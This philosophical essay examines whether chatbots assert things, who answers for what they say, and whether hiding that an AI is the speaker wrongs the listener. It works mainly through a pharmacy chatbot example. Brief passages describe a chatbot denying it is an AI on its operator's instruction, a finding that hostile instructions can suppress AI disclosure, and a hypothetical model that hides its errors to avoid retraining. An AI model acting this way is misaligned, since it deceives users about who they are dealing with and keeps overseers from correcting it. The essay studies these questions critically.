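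Sparrow et al. also claim that an AI's output, like a parrot's squawk, has no conceptual content. A chatbot can say much more than a parrot about what follows from calling something red, but they anticipate this objection and reply that ChatGPT cannot stop when a light turns red, or take responsibility if it fails to stop. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the reply now rests mainly on responsibility, and it would be odd if a sentence lost its meaning because nobody could blame whatever produced it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots' sentences have meanings and can be true or false. It adds that developers who want their models to be honest already assume this, since nobody can measure honesty in output that is neither true nor false.

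### Assertion in whole or in part

Philosophers who deny that chatbots assert things do not all give the same reason. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for making assertions. The speaker's output must have the function of describing how things are, and those who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction the speaker. A model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its output that function, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails the second requirement.

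On William Alston's definition, to assert something is to take responsibility for its truth, and so to be open to blame if it is false. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker apply this definition to chatbots in *Authorship and ChatGPT* (2024). They report that ChatGPT has more than once produced the sentence "The capital of The Netherlands is Rotterdam", but hold that it has never asserted this, because it cannot take the blame. They add that truth was not one of ChatGPT's design principles, so any correct answer it gives is correct only by luck. That is doubtful of any model trained for correctness, but their main argument does not depend on it, since they think that even a model designed for truth could not take responsibility.

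Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts instead from the ethics of conversation. People normally pass on knowledge by cooperating, and the speaker shows a kind of respect by considering what the listener is trying to find out and trying to get it right for her. In a joint activity, that respect should be returned. Someone who asks a lost stranger at a station whether he needs help, then interrupts his reply with "I was only curious", treats him badly. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it no apology. Almotahari infers that the chatbot doesn't have anything like respect for the user, since otherwise she would have a duty to return it. So the chatbot cannot cooperate in the full sense, and therefore cannot assert.

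The weak point is the inference from the missing duty. Almotahari bases the duty on fairness, because a person who benefits from a partner's efforts without contributing is a free rider. He also suggests that people owe chatbots no respect because rudeness cannot harm them. If so, the missing duty shows only that nobody can wrong a chatbot in this way. The chatbot might still reliably tend to work out what the patient needs to know and get it right, which is the half of cooperation that benefits her. Almotahari allows that an adult can have this respect for a small child who does not owe it in return, although he does not count their exchanges as fully cooperative conversations. He also grants that people may get knowledge from models in another way, perhaps as they do from reliable clocks. So his argument, like the parrot, bears on what kind of warrant a listener gets, not on whether she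 gets any.

These arguments assume that a chatbot either can or cannot assert things. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, compare asserting with walking. A child who manages a few hesitant steps is somewhere between a crawler and a walker. Similarly, a toddler who answers "zoo!" when her father asks what she did today may only half understand the word and has no reputation she minds losing, but she is doing much the same thing as an older brother who says that they went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and they think chatbots do it too, with a different mixture of abilities. A chatbot can defend a claim, explain it, and withdraw it when someone shows that it has no support. It also switches between stating facts, asking questions and pretending. Williams and Bayne think it may grasp many concepts more firmly than a young child does, though they doubt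 that it has full beliefs or intentions.

Later evidence suggests that models also have some grasp of the rules of assertion. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it" can be true but sounds absurd when someone asserts it. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested which sentences several models would accept as things a speaker called Robin could say in different situations. In one situation, both the bare claim and the Moore-style sentence were literally true, so a speaker who cared only about truth could have said either. None of the models accepted either one. They seem to apply a rule that speakers should assert only what they believe. But a model could apply this rule to other speakers without being subject to it itself.

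Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that anything can be a speech act in part. This is convincing for promises, since it is hard to see what half a promise would oblige anyone to do. But answering for a statement involves several things, and a speaker may be able to do some of them and not others. Van Woudenberg and colleagues list five uses that readers make of knowing who wrote a text:

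- They keep a record of how often the author is right.
- They know whom to ask for an explanation or a justification.
- They decide what praise or blame the author deserves.
- They judge how seriously to take the text. A declaration of war means more from a president than from somebody's little niece.
- They settle who should receive payment, and who should compensate anyone the text has harmed.

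Van Woudenberg and colleagues say that none of these works for ChatGPT. But testers can keep a record for a fixed version of a model, and a patient can ask a chatbot to justify its answer. She cannot get compensation from the chatbot, though, and it is unclear how the chatbot could deserve blame.

The justification may be worth less than it appears. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) says a proper explanation from a chatbot would, for example, show which training sources mattered most to its answer and how. More text of the kind that explanations usually contain would not be enough. Monti draws on Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication, which holds that anyone who says something seriously also claims that it is true, that it is appropriate and that she is sincere, and that others may challenge each claim. Monti thinks chatbots perform communication without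 being able to make these claims, because they have no experience of the world, no place in a society and no inner life. The lack of experience matters less when a chatbot looks the two medicines up in a database and shows the patient the entry, since a pharmacist who explains her answer is often relying on the same entry.

If responsibility comes in degrees, the testimony gap is narrower for some speakers than for others. A father learns where his toddler has been when she says "zoo!", though on Sparrow et al.'s argument her word would give him no reason to believe anything until another adult vouched for her. An adult who heard Brandom's two-year-old would at least look for smoke. The patient gets more from a chatbot than from a parrot, because she can question it and it may correct itself, but less than from a pharmacist, who can also be at fault and owe her something.

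### The user, the developer and the company

A person can become the author of a text that had none. Van Woudenberg and colleagues imagine a snail on a beach whose trail happens to read "I love you". Nobody has declared anything, but if a walker's partner adds "Really! —Elizabeth" in the sand, the words become her declaration. Similarly, if a pharmacist has a chatbot draft a reply, then reads it and sends it under her own name, she makes its claim her own. Butlin and Viebahn also accept that people can use AI to make assertions on their own behalf.

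Adoption of this kind does not help a patient who asks a chatbot the question herself, because she cannot vouch to herself for an answer she does not already know. It also does not occur when a pharmacist's name appears on a message she never saw. The signature then directs the patient to someone who took no responsibility for the words.

Van Woudenberg and colleagues compare the companies that develop chatbots with publishers, who are responsible for making a book possible but not for each statement in it. They conclude that if a chatbot's text is offensive, nobody has to compensate the victim, not even OpenAI. That goes too far as an account of the law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's argument that a model's output can support a defamation claim even though no human composed it, because such claims have long rested on human error in designing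 or operating a machine. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), OpenAI argued in a Georgia defamation case that it was not responsible for its chatbot's statements. The same paper says it is unclear how the words could be speech at all if they are not the chatbot's speech.

But legal liability would not make the company the speaker. A shopkeeper may have to pay when his sign falls on a customer, but he has not told her anything. The company is the speaker only if the chatbot speaks for it. Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that artificial speech often works like this. When a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour, she says the words, but he makes the request and answers for it. Green and Michel's example is a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever it issues. A pharmacy whose website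 chatbot answers patients' questions looks much like the police department. A Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada similarly when it held the airline to what its chatbot had told a customer. Williams and Bayne object that this covers few of the conversations people have with chatbots, because nobody has endorsed everything a general-purpose model might produce.

Butlin and Viebahn raise a difficulty even for the pharmacy. A person who reads out a script only passes on someone else's assertion. A spokesperson with more freedom makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and she can lose credibility by getting them wrong. A chatbot composes its answers, so it is not much like the reader of a script, but if it cannot assert, it cannot be a spokesperson either. A third possibility seems to be that the pharmacy commits itself in advance to its chatbot's answers about drug interactions.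 A shop can commit itself in the same way to whatever price its till displays, even if nobody in the shop has thought about that price.

In *Group Testimony?*, Miranda Fricker defends a version of the assurance view on which a speaker accepts the listener's trust and so commits herself to deserving it. An organisation can do this too, if its members have jointly committed themselves to being trustworthy about certain questions. Her example is a government committee that reports to the public on the health risks of food additives. If some members accept lavish hospitality from a manufacturer and then soften the report, they have betrayed every citizen who took the committee's word. She contrasts this with an organisation that merely collects news reports and names their sources. People may trust it to take care and feel let down when it muddles the dates, but it has not betrayed them, because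 it has not told them anything.

Whether a pharmacy is like the committee or the news collector depends on what its staff have committed to. If they have jointly committed to answering patients correctly and use a chatbot to do it, the pharmacy has given the patient its word, even though no one there has considered her two medicines. Staff who never tested the chatbot would be breaking that commitment even if its answers happened to be right. An AI company that tells users to check everything its chatbot produces has declined to give its word, and is at best like the news collector.

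Even if there is a speaker behind the chatbot, the patient does not necessarily have more warrant to believe what it says. Miranda Fricker accepts that a person who is told something and an eavesdropper may have equal warrant, though for different sorts of reasons. She also accepts that the speaker's assurance is superfluous if the only question is whether the listener may believe what she hears. She thinks the assurance still matters, partly because the threat of blame helps keep speakers truthful. This reason concerns accuracy and can apply to a pharmacy as well as to a person.

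### Whether a proxy can owe the listener an answer

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that proxies cannot close the gap, because a speaker makes commitments to particular listeners. If a man tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, he is responsible to her for the statement being true and for having a good reason to make it. After a fatal accident with a self-driving car, people look for anyone who should answer for the death, whereas a person who believed a false statement has a complaint of her own against whoever made it.

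Löhr imagines a future home assistant, Alexa 2.0, which takes about a year to adapt to its owner. It tells him that a film starts at 8 p.m., but that is the time in Hong Kong and he is in Amsterdam. When he complains, it apologizes and promises to be more careful about the time. Löhr thinks that people can make sense of such exchanges only by attributing the commitments to the chatbot itself. The manufacturer did not choose these words and could not have predicted them. Yet the chatbot does not seem able to bear the commitments either. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) would also doubt that the apology was serious. In *Chatbot Apologies*, they argue that a speaker needs linguistic agency to perform an apology and moral agency for the apology to matter.

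Löhr is right that speakers owe their commitments to particular people, but this does not mean that only the speaker can owe them. When a receptionist tells a patient that the doctor will see her at three, the practice owes that particular patient the appointment. A pharmacy could owe her an accurate answer in the same way. The objection is stronger for general-purpose assistants, whose makers may not have authorised any commitment to anyone. For such cases, Löhr prefers to broaden the concept of responsibility to cover chatbots, because the alternative is to say that they do not really speak. That would make it correct to call Alexa responsible, but it would not help the owner get a refund for his cinema ticket.

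Another approach could be to supply what a responsible speaker provides without finding a speaker. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, considers what entitles a reliable chatbot to answer yes or no when asked whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. His answer follows the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that a person may assert a mathematical claim only if she has a construction that proves it. Jülich argues that a flat verdict on a high-stakes matter needs a certificate that auditors can check and the public can challenge. For the patient, a certificate might list the trials behind the answer, and a pharmacologist who found a flaw in one of them could challenge the certificate. This would give people much of what they want when they ask a speaker for reasons. It would not compensate a patient who came to harm, so somebody would still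 have to answer for the certificate.

### What would count as a sanction

When a chatbot gives dangerous answers, its developer can retrain or withdraw it, and the chatbot's reputation may suffer. Williams and Bayne report that Butlin and Viebahn set three conditions for any of this to be a sanction on the model itself. People must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to that tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker.

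Chatbots meet the first condition, and Butlin and Viebahn allow that some may meet the second, because human ratings shape a model's behaviour during training. To show why the third is needed, they imagine a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The presses make it more accurate, but nobody would say the users had punished it. Retraining a chatbot looks like an elaborate version of this process. Sparrow et al. similarly distinguish rehabilitation, which a machine might undergo, from punishment, which they link to suffering.

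Williams and Bayne agree that the thermometer asserts nothing, but they think its lack of interests is only part of the reason, since it also cannot explain or defend its readings and has nothing like beliefs. If engineers added these features, they say, it would be less obvious that the thermometer fell short even of proto-assertion. The third condition is also open to doubt, because a dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still assert that his will is in the desk. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is still the kind of being that can care.

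Withdrawing a model is more drastic than retraining it, but withdrawal is bad for the model only if the model has interests. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have interests, a model would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its environment, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition. Confidently denying that chatbots are conscious may be premature, since *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that some philosophers consider it deeply uncertain whether current AI systems are or can be conscious.

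A model's interests would make it careful only if the prospect of loss influenced it while it was composing an answer. It would also have to expect to bear the loss itself, but the developer may replace it with a new version before anyone discovers the mistake. Even then, a model that cared only about avoiding retraining would have as much reason to hide its errors as to avoid them. The same is true of people who fear punishment, so employers inspect their work as well as threatening them.

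Damage to a chatbot's reputation is easier to understand as a sanction on the company that uses it. If patients hear that a pharmacy's chatbot approved a dangerous combination of medicines, some will take their prescriptions elsewhere, and the people who run the pharmacy will care about that. They can then test the chatbot more thoroughly or stop using it for rare medicines, which improves its answers as a pharmacist's concern for her own reputation improves hers. The courts may add less pressure than one would expect. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* notes that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which claimants are unlikely to prove in most cases of AI harm.

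A sanction can make a chatbot's answers more reliable even if it falls on people rather than the chatbot, provided those people can change the system or refuse to use it. Sparrow et al. warn that institutions may instead blame someone who never agreed to vouch for an AI and could not check it. For example, a hospital might make a junior doctor answer for a diagnostic system that she can't inspect or overrule. Her patients would have a person to complain to, but the threat of blame would not make the system's diagnoses more accurate.

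## Whether concealing an AI speaker wrongs the listener

A pharmacy could test its chatbot thoroughly, take responsibility for every answer and compensate anyone harmed, and still let patients think a pharmacist was writing to them. Suppose a patient gets a true and useful answer, and the chatbot is exactly as reliable as the pharmacist she imagines. If the pharmacy has still wronged her, it must have done so by concealing that she was talking to an AI.

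A pharmacy can conceal that a chatbot is answering by staying silent, as with an unlabelled chat window, or by actively pretending, as when it signs the answer with a pharmacist's name or has the chatbot deny being a machine. The four main arguments against concealment concern deception, misplaced trust, choice, and damage to a practice everyone shares. Some count much more against pretence than against silence.

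### A false belief about the speaker

The simplest argument is that the pharmacy deceived the patient:

1. The patient believes that a person wrote to her, and this is false.
2. The pharmacy gave her this belief, or knew that she would form it and let her.
3. Doing this to someone wrongs her if she is entitled to the truth.
4. She is entitled to know whether a person is answering her.

This argument doesn't need the assurance view, since the listener's belief is false on any theory of testimony. Pretence clearly satisfies the second premise, but silence satisfies it only if people expect a human. Marchegiani (2024), in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, argues that users reasonably assume a fluent stranger is a person because until recently only people could converse so well. That reason is getting weaker, since someone who opens a chat window on a shop's website in 2026 may well expect a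 machine, in which case silence leaves her with no false belief.

*Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025) counts mistaking a chatbot for a human as deception even if nobody intended it. It argues that the harm doesn't depend on intent, that intent is often impossible to establish, and that a definition without it makes it easier to hold developers responsible. Under this definition, staying silent about an AI speaker can count as deception. But a user who overlooks a clear label may also count as deceived, although nobody has wronged her. To show a wrong, the argument still needs the pharmacy to have been at least careless about what the user would believe.

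The fourth premise is harder to defend, because people are not entitled to know everything about how a text came to be. *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* (Sahebi and Montefiore, 2026) compares two cases. In the first, someone lets a colleague admire meeting notes that ChatGPT tidied up. In the second, an old friend of a dead woman reads a eulogy at her funeral that an AI wrote in full. Sahebi and Montefiore consider both deceptive but think the first is permissible, since nobody objects to a hidden spell-checker outside a contest such as a spelling bee. The friend may sincerely have wished the dead woman well, but the mourners wrongly believe that the words of the eulogy came from that feeling. Even so, Sahebi and Montefiore would excuse a friend who was too grief-stricken to write in time and who endorsed the text. They conclude that people should disclose AI use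 when it isn't trivial, and that social practices determine what is trivial. This does not explain why concealing an AI pharmacist is less trivial than concealing a spell-checker.

*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) defines honesty without asking what a listener is entitled to. An act is honest if it is suited to building or maintaining the listener's trust that the speaker will cooperate in their shared activity, by giving her objective reasons for that trust. These are reasons that a fully informed, well-meaning bystander would consider when advising her. A bystander who knew about the false signature would surely tell the patient to trust the pharmacy less, even if this answer was good. Honesty comes in degrees, so an unlabelled chat window might be slightly dishonest and a borrowed name much more so. An act can also be honest without increasing trust, so a label is honest even if it puts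 the patient off.

Tarsney (2024) argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter rules against deception than we ordinarily apply to human speakers. On this view, a pharmacy that didn't disclose that an AI wrote its messages could not defend itself merely by pointing out that human staff often leave messages unsigned.

### Trust that nobody has accepted

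When the patient believes what she takes to be a pharmacist's word, she does more than rely on it. She also holds the pharmacist to account. This gives a second argument:

1. Taking someone's word means trusting that person to answer for it.
2. The patient takes the pharmacist's word.
3. Nobody has accepted her trust, because the pharmacist never saw the message and the chatbot cannot answer for anything.
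4. It is wrong to invite trust that nobody has accepted.

*El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) supports the third premise with an argument from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams thought that a person can say the opposite of what she believes while her mind is working properly, but that a machine has broken down if its output departs from the internal state that normally produces it. Álvarez and Espinosa conclude that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

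Williams was writing in 1973. A chatbot today that denies being an AI because it was instructed to is working as its operator intended, not malfunctioning. This seems to strengthen the case against the operator, a person who can be insincere through the machine.

Reliance without trust can also serve people well. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a boy with chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors before his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT and got the right diagnosis. She knew she was consulting an AI, so she had not misplaced any trust.

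Of the four arguments, only this one depends on any part of the assurance view. It assumes that the patient has a claim on the person who tells her something, but not that this person's word gives her extra warrant, which is the part critics have attacked most successfully. Someone who thinks only reliability matters to belief can therefore accept the argument.

However, its third premise is often false. If the pharmacy takes responsibility for its chatbot by explaining mistakes, correcting them and paying for them, it accepts most of what the patient was trusting someone to do. The patient loses only her claim on the named pharmacist, who could truthfully say she knew nothing about the chatbot's advice. The argument applies fully to an anonymous account with no organisation behind it, whether the account claims to be human or just lets people assume so.

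### The choice of whom to depend on

Marchegiani's own argument is about autonomy, the ability to act according to one's values:

1. A false belief about something relevant to a choice makes the choice less autonomous.
2. A fact is relevant if the person must be right about it for the choice to match her intention, or if a reasonable person in her position would take it into account.
3. Whether the other party is human is relevant in both ways.
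4. So hiding it makes her choice less autonomous.

The first half of the second premise is an intention test. For example, someone who boards a train for Cambridge, thinking it goes to Oxford, is not doing what she meant to do. The second half is a materiality test, which Marchegiani adapts from *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a 2015 British ruling on what doctors must tell their patients. To show that an AI's identity passes both tests, Marchegiani compares hiding it to the "hi mum" fraud, in which a thief texts a parent from an unknown number, pretends to be the parent's child and asks for taxi money.

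The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the parent's money goes to a thief while the patient gets a true answer. If she intended to find out whether her medicines were safe, she has done so. Marchegiani admits in a footnote that a passenger bound for Oxford loses nothing by wrongly thinking the train continues to Manchester. The patient fails the intention test only if she meant to ask a pharmacist in particular.

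The materiality test is more promising. Marchegiani imagines a user named Smith who reports a spam post through a help chat. Smith is patient and polite to avoid hurting anybody's feelings, and she answers questions about herself partly because she expects a person to forget details and use some discretion. Wasted politeness is a minor loss, but a patient might mention a pregnancy or a past addiction to someone she takes for a pharmacist, and would reasonably want to know first whether a machine was recording it. She could make this complaint even if the answer she received were true.

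The British ruling also requires doctors to disclose anything that they should know this particular patient would consider important. Marchegiani omits this requirement as irrelevant, but it seems useful here. A patient who has told her pharmacy that she wants to deal only with people has grounds to complain if it gives her a chatbot, even if most patients wouldn't mind.

Missing information is enough to undermine a choice, so the argument applies to silence as well as pretence. It does not rely on the assurance view. One way to respect the patient's choice without labelling everything is to make sure she can find out whether the speaker is an AI. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) propose that a model should always say it is an AI when a user directly asks. They distinguish questions about identity, such as "Are you a human?", from questions about a role.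 A chatbot may agree that it is someone's girlfriend or maths tutor, since an AI can play either part, but it cannot truthfully say it is human.

Asking whether a speaker is an AI is far easier than working it out from the conversation, which Marchegiani thinks users can't reasonably be expected to keep doing. But asking only helps if the answer is honest, and Gausen and colleagues found that operators could suppress disclosure almost entirely with hostile instructions. Nor does it help a patient who sees a pharmacist's name and has no reason to ask.

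### Counterfeit people

In May 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Atlantic* that AI systems which pass for human beings are "counterfeit people" and that governments should ban them. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He argued that societies have always treated counterfeiting money as a grave crime because it destroys the trust they depend on. He wanted laws against making counterfeit people and against passing them along, with "horrific penalties" for disabling the watermarks that would identify them. He compared these watermarks to the pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes. Three years later, Marcus's *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* called such a law more urgent than ever.

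Dennett's argument about trust can be set out in four steps:

1. People can learn from each other's word only while listeners can usually tell when they have it.
2. Each hidden AI speaker makes this harder.
3. If it becomes hard enough, listeners will stop believing real people too.
4. It is wrong to help destroy a practice that everyone needs.

Dennett was known for the view that it is right to attribute beliefs to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. One reader at Daily Nous thought that this left him little basis for calling a useful imitation counterfeit. Others replied that he had never equated having beliefs with being a person. That reply seems right, so his argument would still hold if chatbots turned out to have beliefs. His argument also doesn't depend on the assurance view.

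In *Counterfeit digital persons*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) doubts the comparison with money. He suggests that forgers chiefly harmed the ruler, who wanted control of the currency, and that false money often helped trade when coins were scarce. Britain and other countries later dropped the death penalty for forgery, and their economies survived. He takes the danger from AI seriously but warns that fear of deception can also damage trust if it leads governments to check everyone's identity constantly.

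A commenter on his post, Tim Worstall, pointed out that some counterfeiters used base metal, which destroyed confidence in the coinage, while others used good metal but struck the coins outside the royal mint, which cost the king only his fee. A true answer that a reliable chatbot gives under a human name resembles the second kind of counterfeit. Anyone who accepts it gets full value, so it is not obvious why such answers should make people stop believing what they hear.

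In *Something AI Should Tell You*, Fisher (2024) argues that people can make assertions only because a shared norm requires speakers to be sincere. Liars break that norm, but the practice of assertion can survive a limited number of them. Fisher holds that AI systems are not subject to the norm, so mixing their text with human text is like sending undercover bullshitters into a conversation. If nobody can tell which messages fall under the norm, listeners will stop expecting sincerity from anyone. Fisher admits that this is speculative. The argument also assumes that developers give AI systems little reason to be truthful, which is not true of the accurate chatbot in this example.

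Even if everything the hidden chatbots said was true, people could still lose confidence in signatures. Once patients learned that pharmacies put pharmacists' names on messages the pharmacists never saw, they could infer less from a real signature about who had considered their case. Gausen and colleagues similarly expect that people who are always at risk of meeting a hidden AI will become suspicious by default, which is tiring and makes honest messages harder to accept.

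Pretending to be human does this damage directly, while silence does it more slowly by making unsigned messages harder to interpret. In either case the harm falls on everyone who uses the practice, and the patient's share from one message is tiny. The argument gives society a good reason to forbid concealment, but it doesn't show that this patient has a special complaint.

### Whether a text screens off the thought behind it

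All four arguments depend on the assumption that two identical messages can differ in a way that matters. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, TsviBT (2025) defends this assumption, arguing that how a reader should interpret a text and how she should deal with whoever published it both depend on what produced it. TsviBT rejects the view that a text "screens off" the thought behind it, which would mean that if two people reach the same text by different routes, the difference cannot matter to a reader who has only the text.

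TsviBT objects that anyone who publishes a model's text as a person's writing is "making me interact with nothing". Part of the case is that readers want to ask an author, after publication, what she meant, which alternatives she rejected and where she is still unsure. They also want her to stake some reputation on her claims, and they want to trace those claims to their source. Suppose David decides that people should shun Alice because Bob calls her a cheat and Carol calls her a liar. If Bob and Carol are both repeating what Eve told them, David has one source instead of two. TsviBT thinks that text from a model hides such connections, because it blends unsourced claims into something that looks like consensus.

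A reliabilist can agree with much of this, since the words alone never show how reliable the process behind them is. The essay adds that readers also want a continuing exchange with a mind, and that even if models have minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who posts it.

Several commenters rejected the claim that there is no thought behind a model's text. One said that merely using the models contradicts it, and others pointed out that models already looked things up, ran code and corrected themselves. TsviBT replied that the essay meant deeper abilities, such as creating new concepts. The essay described models "as of 2025", and AI systems have since produced proofs that no person had found, so this part of it is less convincing now. The point about whose testimony the text is does not depend on what models can do.

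Another commenter's objection helps settle where the essay applies. One post might contain a 2,000-digit number that anyone can check is a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, and another might contain Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, supposedly gathered in nursing homes. If both turn out to come from a language model, the number keeps its value but the accounts are worthless. They would be worthless even if each invented story happened to match something a real soldier had done, because the reader would still have no veteran's testimony.

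The veterans' accounts also show that we cannot always change the author and keep the content the same. "I saw this" is false if nobody saw it. The eulogy has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it is presented as an expression of the friend's grief. The answer about the medicines is more like the number, because it is about the world and not the speaker. But the patient cannot check it herself, so she still depends on whatever produced it.

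### Ghostwriters, pseudonyms, form letters and signed drafts

If concealing an AI speaker is wrong, similar concealment among people should be wrong too, unless there is a relevant difference. One commenter on the essay argued that passing off a model's text as one's own is almost the same as paying a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft, and that ghostwriting never caused much trouble because it was expensive. Most people accept that politicians don't write all their own speeches. A minister who delivers one has adopted its claims, so the audience's trust is not misplaced. Listeners who know the custom have no false belief, and few would ignore the speech because an aide wrote it. The low price of AI matters mainly to the argument about shared practices, since a custom that works for a few politicians may fail if everyone adopts it.

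Ghostwriting seems wrong when the words are supposed to show something about the speaker. The mourners would probably have been just as hurt to learn that the friend had hired a professional writer, so their complaint is about who wrote the words and has little to do with AI.

A pharmacist who answers questions on a forum under an invented name hides who she is, but her readers are still trusting a real person. They can question her, and she can build or lose a reputation under that name. Commenters put similar questions to TsviBT, who was posting under a username, and got replies. The pharmacist's readers also know that forum names are often made up, so hers deceives hardly anyone. If she added "Dr" without having the title, or used a colleague's name, the arguments from deception and choice would apply. Calling a chatbot Jane is acceptable on the same terms, as long as users don't take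 the name to mean that it is a person.

The form letter is the closest human parallel to the pharmacy's message. A bank writes to thousands of customers over the printed signature of a director who has neither read the letters nor considered any recipient's case. Almost nobody objects, because recipients understand that the bank is speaking. The letter therefore creates no false belief, the bank accepts the trust, and no reasonable customer counts on the director's attention.

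This suggests that the false name on the pharmacy's message is wrong because of what the patient takes it to mean. She asked about her own two medicines and received what looked like a professional's judgement on them. If every patient knew that the name was a convention and didn't identify the writer, the argument from deception would fail, and so would most of the others. But the convention can't excuse the first pharmacies to adopt it, because their patients don't yet know about it.

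The last case is a pharmacist who has a chatbot draft the answer, then checks and signs it. The patient correctly believes that a pharmacist has told her the medicines are safe. She can hold that pharmacist to account, and the signature has its usual meaning. None of the four arguments gives her much reason to complain. Fisher wants platforms to label AI content in general but sees no case for a label when a person adopts the text as her own. Hosseini, Gordijn, Kaebnick and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about research writing in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*.

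Fisher counts pasting ChatGPT's text into a social media post as adopting it. This is too generous, because someone can paste a text without reading it, and her readers will still assume that she believes it. Moderators at LessWrong found this to be a real problem, and in March 2026 they announced that authors must put AI output in marked blocks, including text that a model drafted and a person edited. They cited TsviBT's essay and worried about authors who, when a reader asked why they were so confident of something, would have to admit that they hadn't written the sentence and didn't really believe it.

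Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who dictates his posts and has a model write them up, suggested that authors could declare that they stand by a text as fully as if they had written it. A moderator replied that he didn't trust people to judge this correctly, and that experienced users also got it wrong, though less often than new ones. The EA Forum (2026) tried relying on authors' disclosures and received low-effort AI posts that began by claiming the author had substantially edited and endorsed them. It now uses AI-detection software to label posts automatically. So an AI-drafted text wrongs nobody if the author has checked and endorsed it, but an endorsement is now weaker evidence that the author checked the text.

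### Concealment as a remedy for prejudice

The most serious objection to the claim that concealment wrongs the listener is that knowing the truth about the speaker may leave the listener worse informed about everything else. Miranda Fricker coined the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which prejudice makes a listener give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Suppose an engineer signs her reports on a bridge with initials because her clients take women's advice less seriously. The clients may believe that a man wrote the reports, but they judge the bridge more accurately as a result. Few people would say she wronged them.

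Hiding that an answer came from a chatbot could also help the patient reach an accurate belief. Suppose the chatbot's answers have a likelihood ratio of 9, so that if she starts at even odds, she should become 90% confident that her medicines are safe. If she dislikes machines and treats the labelled chatbot's answer as though the ratio were only 3, she ends up at 75% and may stop taking something she needs. If the same answer carries a pharmacist's name, and she gives pharmacists a ratio of 9, the false name corrects her mistake and she reaches the 90% that the evidence warrants.

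Listeners often judge text more harshly when they think an AI wrote it, and Sahebi and Montefiore report that listeners also think less of people who use AI. Labels can therefore harm readers by putting them off text that is worth reading. Nanda said that labelling several of his most widely read posts would have been destructive, because he expected labelled text to be poor and not worth his time.

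One reply is that the engineer is protecting herself from an injustice, whereas a chatbot probably has no interests that an injustice could harm. This is true, but it doesn't address the half of the objection about what the patient gets to know. The reply also doesn't apply to people who write with AI's help. If a pharmacist checks every claim but has a chatbot correct her English, people may unfairly trust her less, much as they do the engineer. Her silence about the chatbot seems equally easy to defend.

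A better reply is that listeners should check an AI's answers differently from a person's, even if AIs and people are equally accurate on average. Fisher observes that people judge human speakers by their expertise and likely motives, while language models make different mistakes, such as inventing a plausible reference, for different reasons. The patient who thinks a pharmacist wrote to her may trust this answer the right amount but look for the wrong kinds of error in the next. The engineer's clients do not have this problem, because her sex has no bearing on how her calculations might go wrong.

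Concealing a chatbot also works only while few people know about it. If patients learn that many pharmacists' names belong to chatbots, those who distrust machines will start to distrust pharmacists. Engineers who hide behind initials are different, because even clients who know about the practice can't tell which engineers are women and discount what they say, so the prejudice does less harm. The pharmacy is also a poor judge of whether its patients' doubts are unfair, since Marchegiani notes that companies gain from hiding chatbots that customers dislike. It could instead correct an unfair discount openly, by labelling the chatbot and publishing how often it has been wrong about dangerous pairs.

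The objection still applies to patients who would ignore the record, but it supports leaving the chatbot unlabelled better than it supports passing it off as a person. Under the rule that Gausen and colleagues propose, the pharmacy could omit the label and have the chatbot tell the truth to anyone who asked. That would spare the prejudiced patient a label without lying to her. But another patient may know that the chatbot is as reliable as a pharmacist and still want to consult someone who is personally accountable to her. Giving the chatbot a false name corrects no mistake of hers, and it gets her to accept an arrangement that she would have refused.

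## Sincerity and accuracy observed in AI models

Even when a pharmacy labels its chatbot honestly, a patient may wonder whether the chatbot means what it says. With a pharmacist, she would be asking whether the pharmacist believes her own answer, but with a model, researchers have to define the question before they can test it.

One proposal is that a model is sincere when its output matches its internal states. If the model internally represents the two medicines as dangerous together but answers "safe", the answer is insincere. Another proposal is that a model is sincere if it keeps to its answer when challenged. The patient can test this by asking the model whether it is sure, without looking inside it.

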